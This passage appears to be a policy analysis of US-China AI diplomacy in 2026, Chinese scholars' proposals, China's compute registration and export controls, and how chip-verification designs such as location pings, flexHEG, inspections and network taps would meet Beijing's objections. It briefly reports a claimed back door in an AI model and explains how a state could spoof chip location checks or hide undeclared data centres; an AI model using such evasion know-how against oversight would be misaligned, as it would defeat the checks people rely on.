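US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke of a need to "check brakes before setting off", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China. *People's Daily* called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, as Tian (2026) reports in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s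 Communist Party mouthpiece says*. None of these remarks was about checking compliance.

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they had not begun by the end of August. When Xi visited the White House in September, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes China's one-page statement as light on details.

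American and Chinese accounts used different terms for the technology. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Two months later, the English version of China's official account of their next meeting still used "artificial intelligence".

That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes one sentence on AI, in which Xi asked both countries to coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not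 mention military decisions, so Bessent may have been giving an American interpretation of Xi's broader phrase or describing an agreement that Beijing preferred not to publish.

MOFCOM had threatened countermeasures over the US remote-access rule, which took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Yet the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention chips, compute or export controls, and includes only a general request to address each other's concerns on trade. The disputes had not ended, as Ng (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Beijing seems to have been deliberately keeping AI safety separate from chips.

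Some Chinese experts had recommended leaving chip exports to separate meetings. One surnamed Sun, probably Tsinghua's Sun Chenghao, said this "may help create a better atmosphere", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance*. Separate meetings are sensible for an incident channel, which can work without either side knowing how many chips the other has. Keeping the issues separate would be much harder for a limit on training, because inspectors would be counting the same chips that trade negotiators were arguing about.

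### What the scholars propose

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has held fourteen rounds of Track II dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019. In June 2026, CISS published essays by five Chinese participants in its AI project as *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

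**Sun Chenghao**, a fellow at CISS, writes that problems with verification and a lack of trust in arms control make it harder for China and the United States to discuss AI in nuclear weapons and other strategic systems. He thinks both sides are too secretive about these weapons to become transparent soon, so he would begin with less sensitive subjects. In the military field, he would build on the promise that humans will control nuclear weapons. China and the United States could ask Britain, France and Russia to make the same promise, and might later extend it to powerful conventional weapons.

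In the Chinese version, Sun hopes the promise will gradually become a more binding international norm, but the English version omits the word "binding". He doesn't explain in either version how anyone would check whether the promise was being kept. Sun also considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, because AI might bring some benefits there. He may well be right, but allowing some uses would make verification even harder, because inspectors would have to understand what the AI does, not just detect whether it is there.

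**Qi Haotian**, an associate professor at Peking University's School of International Studies, suggests in his June 2026 essay that the two countries might eventually share limited information about algorithm safety and how they test military AI, so that each is less likely to misjudge the other badly. His Chinese term for testing, 测试验证, refers to engineers' checks on whether a system performs as intended. Sharing the results could reassure an opponent that a drone will not attack by mistake, but could not show how many drones, or how much compute, a country has.

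Qi describes in unusual detail an incident channel whose only task would be to establish whether a dangerous event involving AI is real, confined to one place, disguised or still spreading. The two sides would quickly exchange a standard form with the time of the event, the sectors affected, a first estimate of who was responsible, any signs of disguise and the steps taken to contain it, and would leave the question of blame for later. This is a kind of verification, but it covers only accidents that the country concerned has chosen to discuss, since a country secretly breaking an agreement would have no reason to fill in the form.

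Qi does not expect a shared awareness of danger to be enough to end the cycle of suspicion between the two countries. He would still like them to support minimal international principles, for example that armies may use certain AI weapons only under specific conditions, even if nobody could yet fully measure compliance. He argues that political resistance is so strong that the work has to start small, though many arms control specialists would consider such a principle too weak to be worth much.

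The CISS report's most technical proposal comes from Dong Ting, also a fellow at the center, who writes about disinformation. She wants the two countries to make their labels for AI-generated content compatible. If a Chinese tool produced a fake video, American investigators could then read the label, trace the video to its source and see whether anyone had altered it.

Dong does not discuss chips, but her label, like chip tracking, would give a product a reporting function whose output a foreign government can read. Two differences probably explain why a Chinese scholar can recommend the label without difficulty. It would apply to American as well as Chinese products from the first day, and reading it does not let anyone switch off the tool that made the video.

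**Xiao Qian**, the deputy director of CISS, wants the official dialogue to keep to narrow subjects on which both countries face the same danger. On 12 May 2026 she called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic", according to AI Safety in China. In a *Foreign Policy* essay of 31 August, she says that keeping AI away from terrorists and criminals offers the best chance of early success. She also suggests voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities, emergency contact points, and a joint technical group that would meet regularly to compare methods of evaluating advanced AI and reporting incidents.

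Almost everything on Xiao's list works without verification, because each government would want to stop terrorists whatever the other did. A limit on training would need verification, since each side would gain by breaking it while the other complied. Her technical group might still help with verification later, because two teams that had agreed on how to test a model would find it easier to agree on what an inspector should look for.

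Xiao also asks Washington not to add sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The remote-access rule came out in the same month that the two governments had scheduled their dialogue. She is also frank about her own side, writing that Beijing has yet to publish "a clear agenda or specific objectives" and has left the United States to shape many of the topics.

Her essay shows that the suspicion of back doors has spread from chips to AI models. She reports that a Chinese national vulnerability database had identified what it called a back door in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Meanwhile, American officials were considering extra security reviews of Chinese models. If each country believes the other's software contains hidden functions, they will find it harder to agree on software for an inspector's device.

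**Cai Cuihong**, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in Shanghai, comes closest to stating terms that could apply to a verification scheme. On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit, she set out three principles, summarised by AI Safety in China.

Reciprocity means that both sides exchange information, for example about safety incidents and methods of evaluating models. China would not accept a passive role in frameworks for risk assessment, technology review or compliance that are "defined unilaterally by the US". Bounded scope means that cooperation is limited to a few serious dangers, such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and AI in nuclear command. Openness means that developing countries must take part in AI governance, and that a few technological powers should not run it as a closed club.

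Reciprocity would exclude a US rule requiring data centres to report only their Chinese customers, but not a register covering both countries' chips. Bounded scope is harder for compute verification to achieve. Cai warns that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI as a security matter, and her examples include cloud services and open-source models. A meter on a chip counts operations but can't distinguish those for a weapon from those for a shopping site, so any system that monitors compute will cover much civilian work. Designers could reduce the problem by setting a high threshold, so that only the largest training runs require a report.

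Openness conflicts with the other two. A scheme between two countries would be faster to negotiate and easier to keep narrow, but it might seem too exclusive to Cai. Other Chinese experts worry less about exclusivity. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected foreign policy think tank, argued on 13 May that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead the world towards an effective framework.

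Beijing has created its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, none of them a major Western democracy, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Its work is to provide developing countries with training and access to AI, so it is not an obvious body to host inspectors.

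### American hegemony or a technical problem?

These scholars differ in how far they treat American compute policy as an instrument of power, and Lu does so most clearly. Xiao criticises export controls and what she sees as a habit of treating technology too readily as a security question, but her main complaint is that such measures make cooperation on safety politically impossible. Cai objects to American control of the rules but accepts that both countries need rules. Qi and Dong hardly discuss American motives when they propose their exchanges of information. None of the five essays in the Tsinghua report deals with locating or metering chips, although Xiao and Lu mention compute.

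People in Chinese AI companies make a more technical case against American chip restrictions. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, who spoke to many of them at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, reports an argument that the restrictions make AI less safe because laboratories short of compute have less left for testing. Several people told him that Washington would offer more compute if it really cared about safety. The argument may be partly right, but Graylin also found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority, so they would probably use most of any extra chips to build better models.

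Several people told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for evaluating AI safety in the style of the International Atomic Energy Agency, perhaps linked to the United Nations. He calls it the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation that he encountered. Although the agency inspects nuclear sites, the people he met were supporting a common way to test AI models. Testing a model that its developer hands over is much less intrusive than entering a data centre to look for another model that the developer has not disclosed.

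The same people doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. For some, the most welcome sign of good faith would be for Washington to remove companies such as Alibaba and Tencent from its sanctions and risk lists. Graylin thinks Washington could try this with a few companies and reverse it if necessary. Sceptics answer that it would give China real capability in return for goodwill, which is a fair objection if Beijing offers nothing verifiable.

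Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess an AI system's safety without access to it. Asia Society notes that people in Washington can easily hear this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. Each government worries that the other will use safety checks to learn how its best systems work.

### How far do the scholars speak for policy?

Some of China's leading computer scientists have publicly gone further than its diplomats. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI research institute at Tsinghua, have signed statements on red lines for AI with Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. These meetings of scientists and governance experts produced statements at Ditchley Park in England in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. Asia Society stresses that neither man has formal authority to negotiate. Their signatures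 do not bind the government, but they show that prominent people in China can endorse limits on AI alongside foreigners without evident harm to their standing.

Experts have ways to reach officials. The Foreign Ministry depends heavily on outside specialists, including a Tsinghua institute led by Xue Lan, who also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is the institute's honorary dean. CISS says it does research for the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. Qi writes that Track II talks have influenced policy, but he gives no example. When scholars from these institutes recommend narrow subjects and incident channels, and the two governments then agree on an incident channel, the scholars may have persuaded officials, or they may just as easily have known what officials would accept.

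The ministries that listen to these scholars do not control Chinese compute. According to Asia Society, the Foreign Ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the bodies that manage AI in China. It could negotiate another statement about human control largely by itself, but letting inspectors into data centres would require agreement from the security agencies and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans much of the country's computing infrastructure. The army would also want a say.

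Beijing's choice of negotiators could therefore be an early sign of its intentions. In Geneva in 2024, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation, rather than its arms control department. Arms control officials know how inspections work, while planning commission officials would know where the chips are. The CAC, which had publicly objected to American tracking plans, would also have to agree.

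## Does China object to monitoring compute, or to who does it?

The CAC took part in Chinese compute policy well before it summoned Nvidia over American plans to track chips. In 2023 its party office and other bodies joined the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) in issuing the ministry's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set yearly targets for the country's compute up to 2025. China has since begun to label computing resources and connect them through state platforms, and it demands information from companies that send Chinese technology abroad. These practices are a good test of whether Beijing objects to monitoring compute in general or only to monitoring led by Washington.

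### How China registers its own compute

The party leadership wants a nationally integrated computing system, a network of data centres in which a company in Shanghai could use idle chips in an inland province. Since 2022 the government has planned this network around eight regional hubs. In May 2025 MIIT sent provincial authorities and the main telecoms companies a further plan for connecting computing power across different owners. *Plan to Promote Computing Power Connectivity* (Liang and Cui, 2025) describes the aim as standard access to computing resources that differ in ownership and design.

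Under the plan, each computing resource gets an identifier in a common format, and national, regional and industry platforms collect the identifiers so that users can find a resource, query it and send it work. In explaining the plan, MIIT compares the intended result to water and electricity. According to GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025), the national platform issues the identifiers, monitors operation, publishes market information and manages the rest of the system. MIIT wanted the public compute of the country's leading providers connected by 2026, and nearly all public compute by 2028.

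Operators therefore give state-backed platforms their identifiers and enough technical access for outside users to run jobs. MIIT's explanation does not list the other data they must supply. To match customers with idle machines, a platform would need to know at least roughly where the chips are, what type they are and how many are free. MIIT also wants to schedule jobs across 10,000 accelerator cards (AI chips mounted on boards) and to train models with trillions of parameters on clusters that mix different makes of chip. A platform that arranged such a job would probably know which customer wanted the chips and for how long. BIS wanted similar information about foreign customers when it proposed its cloud reporting rule in January 2024.

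The Chinese system is still far from a complete register. It covers "public" compute, which seems to mean capacity that providers offer to others, so an AI company could probably keep its private training cluster out of it. It also misses chips abroad, and Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on foreign hardware accessed through offshore partners. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, said the country's compute economy was still in its early stages, with incomplete top-level planning.

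The published totals are also hard to use. China had 280 exaflops of compute at the end of 2024, including 90 exaflops for AI, according to a Huanqiu report on the plan. An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second, so the AI share would equal about 90,000 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. The report does not give the precision, and a different precision would change the number of chips.

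An identifier is also much less intrusive than the American tools, because it is just an entry in a directory. MIIT's explanation does not mention any chip function that proves location or lets someone switch the chip off. Beijing can therefore register compute at home and object to a kill switch in an H20 without contradicting itself. An objection to merely reporting who has chips and who rents them would be harder to reconcile with the Chinese system, but Beijing has hardly raised one.

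### The draft AI controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026) puts 23 of them under AI, grouped into large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who attribute the change to China now exporting technology as well as importing it.

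The most detailed account of the technical limits is Rong Zhihui's article in the Chinese magazine *South Wind Window*, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) (roughly, "No more running: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"). According to the article, a model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any of three conditions: at least 10^26 operations in training, at least two trillion parameters, or a ranking among the world's ten most capable models. The training threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and equal to the one President Biden's 2023 order set for developers' reports. A cluster of 20,000 H100s at full speed would take about two months to reach it.

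Chinese regulators are proposing to sort models by the amount of compute used to train them, as a treaty limiting training runs would. This is the closest that China's own rules come to compute verification, but regulators have not proposed to measure the compute. Under the temporary registration rules, exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is covered, and nobody has to check a developer's compute figure against its electricity bill or its chips.

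Rong's threshold for computing clusters is 10,000 accelerator cards. A Chinese company would need a licence to sell a complete data centre of that size to a customer in the Middle East or Southeast Asia, or to hand over the source code of the software that manages it. The draft also covers designs for fairly ordinary chips, including those made with 14-nanometre processes, but not the finished chips, so Huawei could sell its processors in Malaysia but would need permission to sell their designs.

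The draft has broad exemptions. It does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. MOFCOM told reporters that foreign customers may also keep using restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Rong counts DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the world's ten best models, but it is exempt because its developer has published the weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than two trillion parameters and is closed, so Baidu would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's servers.

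AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that officials had discussed with major technology companies whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. The October draft is milder and leaves online access alone. This gives up less control than it may seem to, because a company that serves a model from its own computers keeps the weights and can cut off any customer. There was also a commercial reason to allow online access, since Graylin found in July that foreign users had become the main source of growth for Chinese AI companies.

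MOFCOM began collecting information before the list was final. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let its owner come under foreign control. They must give details of the exporter and the recipient, the country, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. The requirement also covers deals already under way. Within a week, the CCTV-linked account Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Public comments closed on 15 November, but the duty to register lasts until the final list takes effect.

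Xinhua reported that MOFCOM said the list was not aimed at any country. The ministry also cited common international practice in its answers to reporters. Its first claim is slightly less convincing because it promised easier exports for cooperation among members of Beijing's own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Favouring partners is much milder than singling out an opponent for refusal, but China would still be treating foreign recipients differently based on their governments' choices, which is part of what it calls discriminatory in American rules.

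Rong traces the draft partly to Manus, an AI agent developed in China whose makers moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell the company to Meta. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. A rule on changes of control would catch similar deals earlier. Rong also calls the list a bargaining chip for talks on AI governance. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thinks Beijing is showing that it could stop the flow of models, but isn't stopping it now.

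### Rare earths and goods made abroad

China's boldest attempt to track its materials through other countries involved rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. In October 2025 MOFCOM announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to ship certain foreign-made goods to another country if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. A German company selling magnets to a factory in Mexico, for example, might have needed a licence. The rule also covered some goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology. MOFCOM would have judged applications case by case if the goods were for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses.

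An official cannot decide such a case without knowing who the end user is and what they plan to make. The rule would therefore have given MOFCOM information about foreign supply chains, including parts of the chip industry, much as BIS learns about Malaysian data centres from the licence applications it receives. China's Export Control Law of 2020 already lets officials verify end users and end uses, and it requires end users to promise not to change the use without permission.

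MOFCOM had announced the rule ten days after BIS extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year as part of a trade truce. China's suspension began on 7 November 2025, before the licence requirement for foreign-made goods was due to start, and was to last until 10 November 2026. The rule is now in force unless MOFCOM renewed the suspension, as it did on 24 November for a separate ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

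Other Chinese controls on foreign companies did take effect. In February 2026 MOFCOM put 20 Japanese entities, including several Mitsubishi Heavy Industries companies, on a list that bars them from receiving dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). The order binds Chinese exporters and also forbids foreign organisations and individuals to pass Chinese-made dual-use goods to the listed entities. A dealer in Thailand who bought such goods from China years ago could break Chinese law by reselling them to a Japanese shipyard on the list. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) records the order as in force since the day it was announced.

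On 22 June MOFCOM added ten American companies to the same list, some of them in the rare-earth, drone and aerospace industries, according to CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade controls. Two days later, in Announcement No. 26 (2026), MOFCOM set out how officials would handle public reports of violations involving strategic minerals. Tips from competitors and disgruntled employees are a cheap way to trace goods without putting a device in them.

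### Chinese and American rules compared

| | US remote-access rule | Chinese compute platforms | Chinese draft AI controls | Rare-earth rule of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects the information? | Exporters and data centres, for BIS | Platforms under MIIT's plan | Chinese exporters, for MOFCOM | Foreign exporters, for MOFCOM |
| Is the duty mutual? | No | No other state takes part | No | No |
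| Does it reach foreign firms? | Yes, including after the chips are sold | Its orders go to Chinese authorities and telecoms companies | Indirectly: exporters must identify foreign recipients | Yes, including for goods made outside China |
| Does supply depend on it? | Yes, above the threshold | Registration helps providers to find customers | Registration now, licences for restricted technology later | Yes, while the rule is in force |

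The two governments are most alike in how they treat foreigners. BIS wants to know about Chinese customers and MOFCOM wants to know who receives Chinese technology, but neither offers the other information in return. Beijing's complaint about long-arm jurisdiction would apply almost word for word to its own rare-earth rule and its order about Japan.

The two governments also favour their own companies in a similar way. Washington lets American companies in Malaysia file reports instead of getting a licence. Under the October draft, a Chinese company that builds and runs its own data centre abroad would get an automatic licence, which MOFCOM says would be issued almost immediately. Each government accepts paperwork from companies it can summon at home, but wants to decide whether to grant a licence when control passes to someone else.

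The American rule goes further in two ways. It applies to renting compute, while China would leave online access to its models unrestricted. It also makes private companies investigate each other. Liu Xi, an analyst at the Chinese broker Guohai Securities, explains in *计算机行业事件点评：美国对华AI限制再升级 关注国产算力产业链* (2026) that data centres, chip factories and exporters must check whether a Chinese entity directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. DIGITIMES's *美國封鎖中國遠端AI算力 中國客戶成新雲端業者採購紅線* (2026) reports that some sellers have told specialist cloud companies to exclude Chinese customers or go without Nvidia chips, apparently because this is simpler than checking. Those cloud companies could legally serve a small Chinese customer below the threshold, but their suppliers may not let them.

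### Intrusive monitoring or a rival's monitoring?

Beijing seems unlikely to oppose intrusive monitoring as such. Chinese regulators label computing resources, propose to classify models by training compute, and ask exporters who will use a technology and for what. In the rare-earth rule, they were ready to put such questions to companies with no presence in China. The strongest evidence that Beijing does dislike intrusion is that none of these measures puts a reporting or shutdown function inside a chip. That may reflect a principle, but it is equally possible that a government with power over the data centre's owner doesn't need such a function.

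Beijing could answer that its foreign controls are only retaliation. The timing of the rare-earth rule supports this, as does the joint suspension. A government can copy a tactic it considers wrong in order to make the other side give it up. The October draft is harder to explain as retaliation, because MOFCOM presented it as routine management, cited the practice of other major economies and gave its own security reasons, such as malicious code that could attack power or government systems. Graylin had warned in July that such controls would suggest Beijing was adopting the tactics it condemns.

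The other reading, that Beijing opposes monitoring by a rival, fits the evidence much better. The CAC backed a plan to measure compute when Chinese ministries would use the results, but objected to location checks that would help American officials withhold chips. MOFCOM asks who will use Chinese technology and for what purpose, but condemns a US rule that requires operators to find out much the same about Chinese customers.

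Beijing seems to object to any foreign authority, not just a rival, gathering information about Chinese companies without China's consent, and to object most when that authority can use the information to cut off supply. In August 2026 China's Justice Ministry ruled that the European Union had exercised improper extraterritorial jurisdiction in how it investigated Chinese entities in a subsidy case about the retailer JD.com, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities. The EU competes with China but isn't trying to keep it behind in AI, and the case had nothing to do with chips. By contrast, China has admitted hundreds of international chemical weapons inspections under a treaty that it signed.

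Even this conclusion rests mostly on how China treats companies within its jurisdiction. A cloud provider in Guizhou that reports its idle chips to a state platform may gain customers, and it has little choice anyway. The Chinese government would get no similar benefit from giving the same information to American inspectors, who could learn which data centres serve the army or how far Chinese chips lag behind. Most states would likewise refuse to show a foreign government the tax returns they collect from their own companies.

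A better domestic register could also help or hinder an agreement. Beijing would need a reliable count of its chips before it could declare them, and MIIT's identifiers might eventually supply part of that count. But officials who know where all the chips are can choose more carefully which ones to leave off the declaration, so a foreign inspector would still need a way to check the list independently of MIIT.

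## Which forms of compute verification would meet Beijing's objections?

Chinese officials have only had to respond to American tools for controlling exports, and no ministry has publicly assessed a design for mutual verification. But their statements, and the way China monitors its own compute, suggest four objections that any design would face:

1. The mechanism would give a rival government information about Chinese computing.
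2. Someone outside China could use it to disable chips in China.
3. China would have to accept the mechanism, but the United States would not.
4. A limit on AI that relied on it would preserve the American lead in compute.

The CAC's complaints about the H20 covered both reporting and disabling, and Cai Cuihong's principle of reciprocity rules out obligations that bind only one side. The objection about the American lead is partly a guess, because Washington has never offered Beijing a limit, but such an objection would follow from China's demand for equal rights to develop AI.

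| Design | Information for a rival | Power to disable chips | One-sided duty | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location pings run by the seller | Fails: an American company learns roughly where the chips are and may have to tell BIS | Passes, unless the seller adds a lock | Fails: only exported American chips have to answer | Fails: the pings help to enforce the controls that maintain the lead |
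| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) on both sides' chips | Mostly passes: the other side gets signed claims, without models or data | Fails if chips stop when a foreign government withholds a signature | Passes | Depends on the limit |
| Inspections with chip counts | Partly fails: inspectors learn where the chips are and how many there are | Passes | Passes if both sides allow visits | Depends on the limit, and the counts expose the gap |
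| Network taps with recomputation | Mostly passes: the other side gets fingerprints of data and agreed answers | Mostly passes: the equipment could interrupt a connection but not stop a chip | Passes if both sides install it | Depends on the limit |

### Location pings run by the seller

A ping shows roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing. The chipmaker writes the firmware, and the seller runs the servers or hires someone to run them. This design is the closest to general use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes location checks among measures that could be in place in about a year. It suggests that BIS, exporters or accredited outside auditors could do the checking, and that the same methods could later help monitor international agreements.

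An auditor that told BIS only about suspicious chips would partly answer Beijing's objection to being monitored by a rival. But the checks would still apply only to foreign buyers of American chips. To make them mutual, the United States would have to let a joint body ping the chips in American data centres, and Huawei would have to add the same function to its own chips.

Location pings are less reliable when the cheater is a state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the chip's private key as the main weakness. Anyone who extracted the key could make a different device answer the pings from the approved location while the real chip worked elsewhere. Few smugglers could extract the key, but a government with its own chip laboratories might.

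### A second processor in a sealed case

A flexHEG adds a small processor that monitors an AI chip from inside the same sealed case. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) places this "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, so all data and instructions pass through it. It can count the operations in a training run, sign the count with a secret key and combine it with counts from thousands of other devices. A foreign government might then receive a signed statement that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, without seeing the model, the training data or the exact total.

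If someone tries to open the case, a circuit wipes the keys, and the device can no longer sign anything. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The circuit could optionally also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

A device that only signs statements would largely satisfy Beijing, but the same processor can also enforce rules. The power to set those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that each device might have to install new firmware regularly, for example every three months, or disable its AI chip. If every update needed signatures from both Beijing and Washington, and Washington refused to sign during a crisis, China's chips would stop within three months. American chips would stop too, which makes the threat less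 attractive, but Beijing would still have given a rival the power to shut down its chips, which it accused Nvidia of having.

The parties could use the devices only for verification, so that an owner who missed an update would lose the ability to prove compliance but could keep using the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also consider extending the life of existing rules when states disagree, and giving devices a basic set of rules to fall back on. Chinese negotiators would probably prefer the first arrangement, because Washington could not stop them from using their chips by withholding an update.

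Chinese officials would have good reason to read the designs closely. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the tiny security blocks that Ansari describes, which would let chips run only with an authorised licence. Petrie and colleagues expect early demand for flexHEG components to come from companies protecting their models and from US export controls. Chinese officials might therefore first encounter the technology as a condition of buying an American chip, which would make it hard for them to accept it as a neutral verification tool.

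FlexHEG is also late. A *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, the projects received about $4 million in November 2024, which is very little for chip development. In April 2026 Ansari still rated on-chip metering, including flexHEG, as needing research and development, and pointed out that nobody had published how much passing everything through a second processor would slow the chip. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *hardware ai governance lab* page, the lab expected to release its first design profile in late 2026 and to support proof-of-concept systems later. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

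### Inspectors who count chips

Inspections need the least new technology. Each government declares its data centres and gives the other a list of the chips in them, with serial numbers. Inspectors compare the chips with the list, then install cameras and seals so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed between visits. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in. Cameras and seals cannot switch off a chip, and both sides can examine them far more easily than a processor.

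Reciprocal inspection has a good precedent. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* describes how, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In a database covering 33 arms control treaties, bilateral agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. If the United States wanted to inspect data centers in Inner Mongolia, Beijing could reasonably ask to send its own inspectors to data centers in Tennessee.

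Inspectors would learn the exact address, number and make of the chips, which a ping or a flexHEG could keep secret. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that states have managed similar fears before. Nearly all disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and some accepted inspectors and video surveillance near sensitive centrifuge designs, with many precautions. Even so, a chip count would be more awkward for China than for the United States, because it would confirm how far behind China is.

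Counting chips could verify a limit on how many each side has, but for a limit on training, it would only show the most computing a site could have done.

### How many chips must an inspector check?

Inspectors do not have to find every chip on the list. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips but its owner has secretly moved 1,000 of them, or 1%, to another site. An inspector picks a serial number at random and asks to see that chip. The chance that it is there is 99%. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is approximately

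1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 0.01 and n = 299, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99^299, or just over 95%. If 5% of the chips are missing, 59 checks are enough, because 0.95^59 is slightly less than 0.05. The size of the site hardly matters, so 299 checks would be enough for 30,000 chips or a million if 1% were missing.

A small team could do this in a few days. The method works only if the owner hands over the list before the inspector chooses which chips to check, and has no time to borrow chips from elsewhere. The inspector must also confirm that each chip is genuine, since an empty casing with the right serial number would pass a visual check. Smaller thefts are much harder to catch. If only 100 of the 100,000 chips are missing, 299 checks have about a 26% chance of finding a gap. A single missing chip may just be away for repair, so the two governments would need to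 agree in advance on what the owner has to show next.

Random checks cannot find undeclared sites, because the inspector draws serial numbers only from the declared list. A government could pass every inspection while training a banned model at a site it had not declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can usually find a site with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, which draws roughly 10 megawatts, because its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. A site a tenth of that size is harder to spot because it uses the sort of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and hotels. One satellite classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. If the owner deliberately hides the site, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors can rule out even 10,000 to 100,000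 H100-equivalents.

A hidden site with 10,000 H100s running at full speed would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about twelve days. There are enough untraced chips to fill such a site. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain untraced.

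Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onward. If inspectors know how many chips a plant has made and where each one went, a hidden site could use only chips made before the agreement or stolen afterwards. This would work best for chips from TSMC, which makes most of the world's supply. It would work for Huawei's chips only if China also let inspectors into its own chip plants.

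### Fingerprinting the traffic and repeating the work

Network taps could show what declared chips have been doing without giving the details to a foreign government. The most detailed design is by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Together with a working draft called *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, it suggests the following procedure:

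1. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world computes hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and that nobody can turn back into the data.
2. The foreign verifier receives the hashes. The owner keeps the data and declares what work produced it.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random and challenges the owner to account for them.
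4. The owner loads the matching data into a sealed facility, where computers check it against the hashes, repeat the declared work and compare the results.
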